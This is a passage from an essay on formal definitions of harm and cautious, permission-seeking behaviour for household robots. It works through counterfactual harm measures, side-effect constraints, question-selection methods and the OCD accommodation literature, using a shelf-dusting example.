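h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible y*. (For outcomes that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The symbols are as follows:

- a is the action the robot took, such as dusting the shelf.
- x is the context, meaning everything relevant that the action can't affect, such as who lives in the house.
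- y is the actual outcome, for instance that the ornament moved.
- ā is the default action, with which we compare a.
- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and y* is one possible value of it.
- M is a causal model, a set of equations for what leads to what, including chance.
- P is the probability of y* under the default action, given what did happen.
- U is the utility of an action and its outcome, in that context, to the person concerned.

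The second half of the formula subtracts the person's actual utility from the utility they would have had. If the result is negative, the action left them better off, and the "max" replaces it with zero so that a gain in one possible case can't cancel harm in another. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. To find the expected harm before acting, the robot averages h over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

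Richens and colleagues define U by the preferences of the person the action affects, so the measure of harm depends on the resident's own interests. The machine may pursue a different goal, but having that goal doesn't reduce the measured harm.

They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An ordinary utility maximiser is therefore willing to do one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more careful, they subtract a penalty:

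V = U − λh

V is the adjusted utility, and λ (lambda) is the extra weight on harm. Harm and benefit count equally when λ = 0, and a unit of harm counts twice as much as a unit of benefit when λ = 1.

The formula counts only the harm that the robot's choice adds to what would have happened under the default. A seemingly simpler rule, which penalises bad outcomes regardless of their cause, can go wrong. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. An assistant designed to avoid variable returns will shrink or cancel her investment rather than make a trade that is certain to add $10, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A robot that minimised the number of displaced ornaments might likewise restrain the cat.

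### Dusting one shelf for two residents

Suppose the robot can dust a shelf or leave it alone, and dusting has a 0.1 chance of displacing the ornament. The payoffs are invented.

| Outcome | Utility to the sensitive resident | Utility to the indifferent resident |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf dusted, object in place | +1 | +1 |
| Shelf left alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf dusted, object displaced | −9 | +1 |

The default action is to leave the shelf alone. For the sensitive resident, dusting has a 0.9 chance of a gain of 1, so the expected benefit is 0.9. It also has a 0.1 chance of a loss of 9, so the expected harm is 0.9 and the net is 0. The indifferent resident gains 1 whatever happens to the ornament, so his expected benefit is 1, his expected harm is 0, and the net is 1.

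| | Sensitive resident | Indifferent resident |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of dusting | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected harm of dusting | 0.9 | 0 |
| Net, with no extra weight on harm | 0 | 1 |
| Net, with λ = 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

If λ, the extra weight on harm, is zero, a robot working for the sensitive resident is indifferent between dusting her shelf and leaving it alone. With any positive λ, the net value of dusting her shelf falls below zero, so the robot leaves it alone. The net value of dusting his shelf stays at 1 however large λ becomes. Richens and colleagues would class dusting her shelf as "strictly harmful" whatever the value of λ, because leaving it alone has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

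A steadier arm would change the answer. If p is the chance of displacement, dusting is worthwhile for the sensitive resident only when p is below 1/(10 + 9λ). This threshold is 10% with no extra weight on harm (λ = 0), about 5.3% at λ = 1, and 1% at λ = 10. Giving harm extra weight need not reduce the benefit much. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

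The extra weight has much less effect when the robot doesn't know the resident. Even if everyone with ordering symptoms (5.3% of adults) were as sensitive as the first resident, the expected harm of dusting for a stranger would be about 0.05 and the net benefit about 0.95. λ would have to be roughly 20 for the robot to leave a stranger's shelf alone. With a weight that large, the robot would also turn down many jobs that people would have welcomed.

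The payoffs don't include how the resident feels while waiting for the robot. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that exposure to an unwanted risk can be a harm even if nothing comes of it. If the sensitive resident dreads every dusting, and the dread lowers each payoff by 2, the good outcome falls from +1 to −1 and the bad one from −9 to −11. The robot would then harm her every time, even on the nine occasions in ten when it puts the ornament back perfectly, so the expected harm rises from 0.9 to 2 and the expected benefit falls to zero.

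### A definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues also use causal models, but they answer a yes-or-no question about an event that has already happened. In place of a default action, they have a default utility, written d. It is the level of utility below which an outcome can count as harm. Their model has these parts:

- X is a variable for the event in question, x is what happened, and x′ is an alternative. Here, x could be "the robot moves the ornament" and x′ "the robot leaves it alone".
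- O is the outcome, and o, o′ and o″ are particular outcomes.
- u gives each outcome a utility between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best).
- A set of equations fixes how the variables depend on each other, and a context supplies the background facts.

The event X = x harms a person if there are an outcome o and an alternative x′ that meet two conditions:

H1. u(O = o) < d.

Condition H2 requires that, for some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and that O = o has lower utility than O = o′.

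The event *strictly* harms the person if a third condition also holds:

H3. u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is what would have happened if X had been x′.

H1 requires the person to end up below the default. H2 requires the event to have caused that outcome rather than a better one. H3 excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse.

Much depends on what "causes" means. In the simplest case, the event causes the outcome if changing x to x′ would have changed o to o′. But Beckers and colleagues also allow us to hold some other facts fixed at their actual values while we make the change. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the cat didn't touch the ornament, so we may hold that fixed too, and the robot no longer has an excuse. Richens and colleagues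 reach the same verdict in such cases by ignoring harm or relief that comes about through someone else's actions. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the modeller too free to choose which causal routes to ignore.

We can apply the definition to the shelf by rescaling the sensitive resident's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. A displaced ornament is worth 0, an untouched shelf 0.9, and a dusted shelf with everything in place 1. We set the default, d, at 0.9. If the robot displaces the ornament, her payoff is 0, which is below the default, and leaving the shelf alone would have kept it at 0.9. All three conditions hold, so the robot has strictly harmed her. On the same scale, the indifferent resident gets 1 from a dusted shelf even if the ornament moves, so H1 fails and the robot has not harmed him. If the robot skips the shelf, both residents get 0.9, which is not below d, so the omission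 problem does not arise.

### Who chooses the default?

The resident's utilities measure how much each outcome matters to her, but they don't determine the default. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever is using the measure. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it and expect reasonable people to disagree. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues think that a shop assistant who withholds golf clubs from a customer who has already paid for them harms the customer, but a friend who keeps her own clubs does not harm the person who hoped to get them.

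The choice of default action can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose its maker takes ordinary dusting as the default, since people buy the robot to dust. Dusting then does no harm under the formula, because it is compared with itself. Leaving the shelf alone has an expected harm of 0.9, because nine times in ten dusting would have given the sensitive resident +1 and she gets 0 instead. With any extra weight on harm, the robot now dusts her shelf, even though her utilities and the chance that the ornament will move haven't changed.

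Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint. Suppose the default is for a doctor to follow clinical guidelines, and a patient reacts terribly to the recommended drug. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss almost the same case and reply that "no treatment" is the natural default there, because the question is about what the drug does. That is sensible, but the default then depends on which question someone wants to ask, and a manufacturer defending itself in court might prefer a different question.

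A default utility is harder to manipulate in this way, because following the usual procedure no longer guarantees a finding of no harm. But somebody still has to set the default. A resident might insist on d = 1 if the maker had promised her a clean shelf with nothing moved, and skipping the shelf would then count as harm to both residents.

Whether an action counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, and the other would have injured him more badly, so the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered clear. If the model includes that third option, the harm is strict. A robot maker that lists only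 "dust" and "leave alone" also omits an option, dusting around the ornament, which could have given the sensitive resident a mostly clean shelf.

So these definitions do not measure harm purely by the person's own interests. Her interests determine the size of each loss, but someone else may choose the default from which the loss is measured. The resident could choose the default herself, but she would need to know that there was one.

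### When people are wrong about their interests

A man insists that the robot leave a stack of newspapers against the heater because he wrongly believes the heater is disconnected. If harm is whatever goes against his wishes, moving the papers harms him.

The formula can handle this case because it keeps the causal model M separate from the utility U. The man wants his papers left where they are, but he cares much more about his flat not burning down. His mistake is about what will happen, so the robot can correct it in M without changing U.

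Mistakes about value, if they exist, are harder to handle. Beckers and colleagues normally use the utility function of the person whose harm is in question, but they suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, we may want to use the parent's. Extending that exception to adults would let a robot's maker replace the resident's priorities with its own and still report the result as her utility. That would bring back a single standard for everyone, without the public scrutiny that made such a standard attractive.

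A better reply, which desire theorists also give to Parfit's drug example, is to give priority to what the resident wants for her life as a whole. Her utility function should cover a long enough period to include any bad effects that relieving her distress now would have later. This answers the objection that the view takes every passing wish at face value, though the robot still has to find out how she ranks her desires.

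### When people have got used to less

After years of careless cleaners, the blind resident might give up using landmarks, keep her glasses in her pocket and stop reaching for anything on the shelf. When the robot then moves the ornament, it makes no difference to her, so the harm is zero under both formulas. Together, the cleaners and the robot have made her room much less useful to her, yet the robot appears to have done no harm.

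In the Blog of the APA, Baleshta cites Catharine MacKinnon's point that if we look neutrally at what inequality has produced, the harm becomes "just the way things are". Baleshta proposes to measure harm by its effect on *relational* well-being, which includes a person's social position and what other people and institutions make possible for them. Someone who goes blind may suffer no harm from it if they have assistive technology and live where blindness carries no stigma, but someone with neither advantage probably suffers a great deal. An assessor using this approach would have to ask why the blind resident no longer uses her shelf.

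A defender of the counterfactual view could reply that the comparison covers too short a time. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a whole policy as well as a single action. If we compare years of careless cleaning with years in which everyone put things back, the loss reappears. This seems right for the cleaners as a group, but we would still not know how much of the loss to assign to a robot that arrived last week.

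A robot could also correct too much. Thomson thought that a sighted person "leads a thicker, richer life than a blind person does", and a robot designed on that assumption might discount what a contented blind resident said about her own life. Shiffrin notes that on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people used sign language, deafness may have been a much smaller harm, or none at all. People who say they are content with an unusual life are often right. In the resident's case, there is a specific reason for suspicion, because she used to rely on the shelf and stopped when others kept disturbing it. Without a history like that, her own account of what matters to her seems the better guide.

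### What the number leaves out

Suppose a displaced ornament is worth −9 to both the resident with OCD and the blind resident. The two losses are equal in the formulas, but the robot should respond to them differently. It could repair most of the blind resident's loss by telling her where the ornament is now, but telling the resident with OCD might alert her to a change she hadn't noticed.

A single number is the right tool for deciding whether to dust, because the robot has to weigh a clean shelf against an upset resident. But the robot can also keep a description of the outcome. In both definitions, utility is a number attached to an outcome, and the designer can define outcomes in as much detail as they like, for example by treating "ornament moved, resident not told" and "ornament moved, resident told" as different outcomes. The reason for the resident's distress is lost only if the designer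 keeps the number and discards the description. Keeping the reason has a drawback, though, because it may be more private than the size of the distress.

Shiffrin's complaint about symmetry is harder to answer. In the dusting example, nine clean shelves make up for one ruined afternoon. Setting the weight λ to 1 raises that number to eighteen, but at any fixed weight, enough clean shelves will make up for the harm. Shiffrin describes a patient who is glad, on balance, of a benefit that doctors gave her without her consent, but who can still reasonably demand compensation for the harm they did in providing it. Since Richens and colleagues calculate harm and benefit separately before combining them, a robot could at least record harm separately. After ten dustings in which nine clean shelves made up for one ruined afternoon, the record would still include a harm of 9 to the resident.

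## The case for leaving things as found and asking first

The dusting calculations relied on a number, −9, for how much a displaced ornament matters to one resident. A robot on its first morning in the house doesn't have that number, or know whether it works for her or for the indifferent owner. Ruining her afternoon by moving an ornament would be a much worse mistake than leaving his shelf dusty, because it can't be undone, while the shelf can be cleaned the next day.

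One response is that a robot that does not know a person's sensitivities should change as little as it can and ask before changing more. The robot does not need a theory of well-being or a diagnosis of the resident, because she decides what may be moved and it leaves everything in place until she does.

### Two constraints from 1994

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, treated Asimov's law as a problem in planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They imagined two machines that do what they are told but cause damage along the way. A road robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup.

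A designer might try to prevent this by building safe habits into the machine. Weld and Etzioni objected that the designer would have to re-engineer those habits for every goal the machine might pursue, and re-engineer the machine for every user if users had different notions of harm. A utility function could represent those differences, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They chose instead a list of constraints, which an ordinary planner can check with less computation. Each house can have its own list without changes to the machine.

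The first type of constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement such as "the ornament is in its place". Let W₀ be the state of the world when the robot receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, at every step j and for every object that C covers:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

The robot must not make C false, even for a moment, but it doesn't have to make C true. If someone left the ornament on the floor last night, the constraint doesn't require the robot to pick it up. A resident can add as many dont-disturb constraints as she likes without contradicting herself, because a robot that does nothing satisfies them all.

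The second type, restore(C), is weaker. It concerns only the final state, Wₙ, and it gives way to the goal, G:

if C holds in W₀, then either C holds in Wₙ or G requires C to be false.

A robot that lifts an ornament, wipes underneath and puts it back exactly where it was satisfies a restore constraint but breaks a dont-disturb constraint. Weld and Etzioni intended restore constraints for things like hanging up phones and closing drawers.

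Dont-disturb constraints take priority over a person's commands, and commands take priority over restore constraints. If the resident orders the robot to dust, and it can't do so without moving an ornament under a dont-disturb constraint, it refuses. If the ornament is only under a restore constraint, the robot dusts and puts the ornament back if it can. The same object may therefore need different treatment in different homes. The resident with OCD probably needs dont-disturb constraints. Restore constraints might be enough for the blind resident, provided she doesn't reach for her glasses while they are out of place. The indifferent owner needs neither.

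### Four ways to repair a plan

Suppose the resident's constraint is dont-disturb("the ornament is in its place, or she has agreed to let the robot move it"). She asks the robot to dust the shelf, and the planner considers wiping it from end to end, which would push the ornament out of place. Before it adds an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Here it finds that wiping breaks the constraint unless she has agreed. Weld and Etzioni's planner then has four possible repairs:

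- To *disavow* the problem, the planner checks whether the effect was already true at the start. If a visitor knocked the ornament out of place yesterday, wiping the shelf can't newly put it out of place, so the action may stay in the plan.
- To *confront* it, the planner looks for a condition on which the effect depends. Wiping moves the ornament only if the cloth reaches its base, so the planner adds the subgoal of keeping the cloth away from the base. In other words, the robot dusts around the ornament.
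- To *evade* it, the planner makes the other half of the constraint true. It adds a step before the wiping, in which the robot obtains the resident's agreement.
- If no other repair works, the planner must *refuse* the action and look for another way to clean the shelf, such as a puff of air. If it finds none, the robot declines the order.

Disavowing could go badly for the resident with OCD. If her ornament is already slightly out of place, the robot would be free to push it to the other end of the shelf. She could prevent this with a second constraint that protects the ornament's exact position when the robot starts.

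Evading is the most interesting repair because it makes asking first part of the plan, but this planner can't really ask a question. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the robot starts with complete and correct information, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. Under those assumptions, a plan can include "ask her" only if she is certain to say yes. They wrote that weakening these assumptions was the most important problem they had left open.

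A planner with restore constraints first finds a way to dust without considering tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each thing the dusting would leave out of place, and abandons any cleanup goal it can't meet. The robot may therefore choose a method that makes a permanent mess when another method would have made none. This didn't happen in the cases Weld and Etzioni investigated, partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers can be reversed.

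### What the robot can't put back

A resident who fears contamination may mind that the robot handled her ornament at all, even if it put the ornament back perfectly. For her, C is "the robot has not touched the ornament", and once that is false, no later action will make it true. A restore constraint would not help her, because the planner would post the cleanup goal, fail to meet it and move on. She needs dont-disturb, as does a resident who would be distressed by seeing the ornament in mid-air, or one whose idea of "back in place" is more exact than the robot's.

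But a robot that leaves everything as it found it can't clean, because the dust was there too. It can't move either, since that changes its own position in the room. Before it can do anything useful, someone has to tell it that it may change these things.

TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, turned such permissions into a general method called whitelisting. The designer lists the changes the machine may make, and the machine is penalized for any other change. TurnTrout compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisted one in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases and the whitelisted one caused no side effects. If the designer forgets to list a change, the machine misses an opportunity but breaks nothing. It can also ask to add a change to the list if many of its plans require it.

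The version TurnTrout tested counts only changes in what an object is, such as a vase becoming a heap of shards. Moving an ornament five centimetres to the left would incur no penalty, because it is still an ornament. TurnTrout admits a similar gap with information, since the machine would incur no penalty for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. To the blind resident, the order and spacing of the things on her shelf are information. So even the rule "change as little as you can" depends on a choice about which changes to count, and people with different sensitivities would choose differently.

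A rule against changing things must also specify whose changes it covers. TurnTrout calls a machine "clingy" if it avoids changing things itself and also stops other people from changing them. A clingy robot might shut the ornament in a cupboard to protect it from its owner. Weld and Etzioni avoid this by making the robot responsible only for its own actions. But if a visitor moves the blind resident's glasses case, that robot will leave it in the wrong place.

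They considered a version in which the robot also tidies up after other people. But a robot that doesn't know what those people are trying to do might clear away things they are still using. They also suspected that people would find a robot that watched for their mistakes "extremely annoying".

### Choosing which question to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gave the cautious robot a way to ask for permission to change more of its environment. The paper divides the features of the environment into three groups. The robot has permission to change the free features and is forbidden to change the locked ones. It has no instructions about the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It then looks for the best plan that changes only free features.

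A plan that leaves every unknown feature as found may be slow or poor, and sometimes no such plan exists. The robot could ask about every unknown feature, but Zhang and colleagues reject that as "unbearably tedious". They want the robot to ask a single question about a small number, k, of carefully chosen features.

The robot first eliminates features that can't affect its plans. A feature is relevant only if the best plan would change it under some set of answers. The robot works out its best plan assuming it may change every feature it is unsure about, and notes which ones that plan changes. It then assumes it may not change some of those and plans again, repeating this until no new features turn up. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving one of two boxes.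 No best route involves the third box or the third door, so the robot needn't ask about them.

Next, it chooses among the relevant features by minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what the robot achieves after its question and what it could have achieved with a better one. The largest regret that a question q could lead to is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)]

where q′ is any other question about the same number of features, and F is any set of unknown features that the user might be happy for the robot to change. The maximum is over all choices of q′ and F. The function u gives the value of the best plan that is safe once the user has answered. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR.

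Suppose a robot can choose from four ways to dust a shelf, with invented values, and may ask about one thing.

| Plan | What it moves | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the shelf and wash it | Ornament and books | 10 |
| Slide the books along and wipe behind them | Books | 7 |
| Lift the ornament and wipe underneath | Ornament | 6 |
| Dust around everything | Nothing | 4 |

If the robot asks about the ornament, the worst case is that the resident says no but would have let it move the books. It gets 4 when it could have had 7, a regret of 3. If it asks about the books, the worst case is that she says no but would have let it lift the ornament. It gets 4 when it could have had 6, a regret of 2. So it should ask about the books. The best plan doesn't affect the choice, because one answer can't give the robot permission to move both things.

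Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated trials, in which a robot crossed a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that it might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, with less computation than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about almost all of them, the method of choosing questions made little difference.

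They also considered permissions that come with conditions, such as "you may open the door if you close it afterwards". Closing the door takes only one extra step, so the robot gains little by asking whether it may leave the door open, and would do better to ask about the carpet. Similarly, a robot that can easily put an ornament back should ask whether it may touch the ornament at all, rather than whether it may leave it somewhere else.

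*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers cases where the robot starts without a safe plan. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Minimax regret doesn't require the robot to know how likely each answer is, which helps in a stranger's house. But the robot will ask about the books even if nearly everyone refuses to let a machine near theirs. Someone also has to fix the number of features in advance, without weighing the benefit of a question against the bother it causes. And a robot that treats every unknown feature as locked will leave a shelf dusty however small the chance that anyone would mind the dusting.

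### When a question is worth its cost

A robot with a rough idea of the odds can weigh these things against each other. Suppose the dusting payoffs are the same as before, but dusting is certain to displace the ornament. Let p be the chance that the resident is sensitive, and c the amount by which asking her lowers the payoff.

- If the robot dusts without asking, it gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 9 with probability p. The expected value is 1 − 10p.
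- If it leaves the shelf alone, the value is 0.
- If it asks, it dusts only when she doesn't mind. The expected value is 1 − p − c.

Asking is better than dusting without permission when c, the burden of the question, is less than 9p, and better than leaving the shelf alone when c is less than 1 − p. At p = 0.05, dusting without permission is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.95 − c, so the robot should ask if c is less than 0.45. That limit is fairly generous, at almost half the value of a clean shelf.

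| Chance that the resident is sensitive (p) | Dust without asking | Ask, before subtracting the cost | Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | −8.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Asking is most useful at p = 0.1, where dusting and leaving the shelf alone are equally good. When p is much lower, the robot should usually just dust. When p is much higher, it should usually leave the shelf alone, because it can already guess the answer. "Always ask first" is therefore a poor rule when p is far from 0.1.

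Asking is also less valuable when the robot is more skilful, so a maker who improves the robot's grip also reduces how much it needs to ask. In the earlier example, dusting displaced the ornament only one time in ten, and the sensitive resident's expected benefit and harm cancelled out. If the robot gives harm no extra weight, her answer makes no difference to the expected result, so asking has no value. With λ = 1, asking is worth 0.9p, or 0.045 at p = 0.05.

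An answer can remain useful for a long time. If the robot dusts every week, one reliable answer at p = 0.05 is worth 52 × 0.45, or about 23, over a year. That could justify quite an intrusive conversation on the first day. It doesn't justify repeating the question every week, because after the first answer p is close to 0 or 1, and the robot would learn very little by asking again. It should do so only if it has reason to think things have changed.

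So far, the resident's answers have always been correct. Let e be the chance that a sensitive resident agrees anyway, perhaps out of politeness or because she can't predict how the shelf will look to her. Asking then beats dusting without permission only when

c < 9p(1 − e).

If a third of sensitive residents agree when they shouldn't, the limit at p = 0.05 falls from 0.45 to 0.30. For the resident with dementia who no longer remembers that she owns the ornament, e may be close to 1, in which case asking her is almost useless and the robot has to rely on its own estimate of p.

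### What questions cost the person who answers

The variable c stands for several kinds of bother, some of which Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured in *EgoAsk*. In their system, a person wears smart glasses that share their view with a household robot. EgoAsk picks out an object in view and retrieves tasks in which the robot might later handle it. A language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, then identifies personal facts that could change what the robot does, such as who owns the object.

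EgoAsk discards facts the robot has already learned, then scores each remaining gap in the robot's knowledge from 0 to 2 on its relevance to what the person is doing (R) and its usefulness in future tasks (U). It asks about the gap with the highest product, V = R × U, or asks nothing if every product is zero. For example, it might ask someone drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

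Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tried three ways of teaching the robot while they tidied a simulated home. Each person put away five objects per round. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another it saved its questions until they had finished, and in the third EgoAsk questioned them as they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions about each object, or fifteen per round. Participants rated each kind of burden from 1 to 7, with 7 the greatest.

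| Measure | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Number of people who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions made it easier for people to work out what the robot needed to know, and overall workload didn't differ significantly between the rounds. The evidence on interruption is weaker, because the test across all three rounds was not significant (p = 0.096), although a comparison of the two rounds with robot questions just reached significance (p = 0.046).

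The results also suggest a problem with the proposal that residents should declare their own exceptions, because participants found it hard to know what to declare. One realised, when the robot asked, that the usual place and use of a laptop were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". A resident who has always kept her ornament in one spot might never think to mention it. We should therefore compare the burden of a question with the effort of volunteering the same information, and with the chance that the resident leaves something out.

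Participants had complaints too. One found the many detailed questions disruptive, and another wanted a way to pause them. A third objected that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. That could matter a lot to someone who has just said "don't move this", because the robot might have taken "this" to mean the ornament, the shelf or something else.

Hu and colleagues' study has clear limits as a guide to real homes. Each person took part in one session, and the experimenters supplied the objects and asked participants to treat them as household belongings, so nothing the participants treasured was at risk. The experimenters also didn't measure whether what the robot learned was accurate.

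EgoAsk's scoring rule is also poorly suited to finding sensitivities, because it favours questions about whatever the person is using at the time. An ornament that nobody has touched for years would probably get a relevance score of zero, so the robot would never ask about it. Yet it may have stayed in place because someone can't bear to have it moved.

### Consulting a language model instead

A robot can also reduce the burden on the resident by directing its questions elsewhere. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, present APOLLO, a system that decides where a robot should put loose objects. It uses a small model trained on a few examples of how one person arranged one room. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every available surface and to UNPLACED, the option of not putting the object away.

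APOLLO then subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference is below a threshold, it queries a large language model and uses its answer. With a threshold of 0.05, APOLLO would act on its own if the bookcase had a probability of 0.50 and the desk 0.20, but would query the language model if the figures were 0.40 and 0.37.

Collin and Ayub call the UNPLACED option abstention, but here abstention means a machine's choice not to act because it is unsure what the person would accept. UNPLACED is a prediction that the object doesn't belong in the arrangement, and APOLLO can make it with confidence. When APOLLO is unsure, it passes the decision to a language model that has had no contact with the resident either, instead of holding back.

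Collin and Ayub tested the system on APOR, a set of simulated rooms they created to include objects that a robot should leave unplaced. The figures below are average accuracies.

| Method | All objects | Objects the robot should place | Objects the robot should leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| Language model alone | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| APOLLO (both) | 39% | 25% | 47% |

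Consulting the language model made APOLLO better at placing objects and worse at leaving them alone. In the most complex third of the rooms, its accuracy on objects it should have left unplaced was only 38%. APOLLO scored 61% on PARSEC, an existing test with no option to leave objects alone, and each of its two parts scored 59% by itself.

Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly moving an object does nine times as much damage as failing to put one away, APOLLO's gain of one percentage point in overall accuracy is probably not a good enough reason to choose it. These figures are limited evidence about real homes, because a language model generated the thirty residents and their arrangements in APOR, and Collin and Ayub then adjusted how often objects should stay unplaced. They describe the results as a proof of concept and plan to study real users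 next.

### Offering choices when a request is vague

A robot can also make its question easier to answer by suggesting specific tasks. "Do you want me to pick up the sock?" takes less effort to answer than "What would you like me to do?" *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) applies this to ambiguous requests such as "help me with the laundry". It generates up to ten possible tasks for a home robot, scores each one for how well it fits the situation and for how likely this person is to want help with it, and multiplies the two scores. The robot then offers the best candidates, and the person chooses.

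The preference score comes from comparing the physical and mental demands of tasks people do themselves with those of tasks they give to the robot. Aliasghari and Nejat used videos of a user who needed the robot to reach high in one scenario, bend down in the second and lift heavy things in the third, and ran each scenario ten times. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions fitted the user's pattern and helped to start the washing in nine, ten and ten trials respectively. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in seven of the reaching trials and six of the lifting trials.

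The robot's average time to produce its suggestions ranged from 56 to 76 seconds. A faster setting cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell to 8, 10 and 7. The delay should also count towards c, because someone standing at a washing machine may have started it before the robot speaks. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet run a user study, so they don't know whether people would accept the suggestions.

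PARAssist's questions are about what the person wants done, but someone can want a task done and still mind a side effect. In the reaching scenario, the robot most often offered to move a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. A yes from the user gives the robot permission to move the clothing, but doesn't settle whether it may push a bottle of detergent aside to reach it. The resident with OCD may care more about the bottle being moved than about the clothing.

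### When the question itself does harm

The calculation above used the same penalty for asking any resident, but a question about an ornament could bother a sensitive resident much more than an indifferent one. The resident with OCD may not have been thinking about the ornament. If the robot asks to move it, she may picture it out of place and spend the next hour checking that it isn't.

Let s be the cost of the question to a sensitive resident, and let c now be its cost to anyone else. The expected cost is

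(1 − p)c + ps.

Suppose p = 0.05 and c = 0.05. If the question upsets a sensitive resident as much as moving the ornament would, then s = 9 and the expected harm from asking is about 0.50. This is above the limit of 0.45, so the robot would do better on average to dust without asking. If s = 4, the expected harm is about 0.25 and asking is worthwhile, but most of that harm still falls on the sensitive resident.

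Asking could also reinforce a compulsion. Suppose the robot asks every morning, the resident says no, and it confirms that the ornament hasn't moved. She feels better for a while, but after a few weeks the exchange may become a ritual she needs before she can settle. This is an inference from how compulsions work. The EgoAsk study can't be used to estimate how often it would happen, because its questionnaire covered the work of teaching a robot, not obsessions.

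A designer can reduce these risks by having the robot ask fewer, less pointed questions. On the first day, the robot could ask, "Is there anything in this room you'd like me to leave alone?" That question doesn't draw attention to the ornament, and a written version would let the resident answer when she felt ready. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the boxes are either all movable or all not, the robot need ask about only one. One answer could cover a whole shelf in the same way.

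The robot could then follow her answer without mentioning it again. That would spare her the daily question, but it would also keep the shelf exactly as she first asked, even if she later wanted to get used to small changes.

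## The case that relieving distress can do harm

The resident with OCD may never again find her ornament out of place if the robot follows her instruction perfectly. Many clinicians who treat OCD would be uneasy about that. They accept that her distress is real and that a moved ornament can ruin her afternoon, but they think that relieving the distress every time, over months and years, helps to keep the disorder going.

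### How relief can maintain a compulsion

When the resident sees the ornament in the wrong place, she puts it back and the bad feeling fades. That relief makes her more likely to do the same next time, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. She never finds out how she would have felt an hour later if she had left the ornament alone. Barkhuff calls this sequence the OCD cycle, in which a compulsion brings temporary relief but tends to make the symptoms worse in the long term.

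Other people can also provide the relief. A husband may straighten the ornament before his wife sees it, or promise her that nobody has touched it. This is called accommodation. Kuru and colleagues explain that, much like a compulsion, it lowers anxiety quickly and so prevents the person from getting used to it. Palardy, El-Baalbaki and colleagues (2018) add in *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* that it can keep people from confronting irrational beliefs. In *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress*, Pontillo, Demaria and colleagues (2020) suggest that patients whose relatives accommodate them may not notice how much less they can do for themselves.

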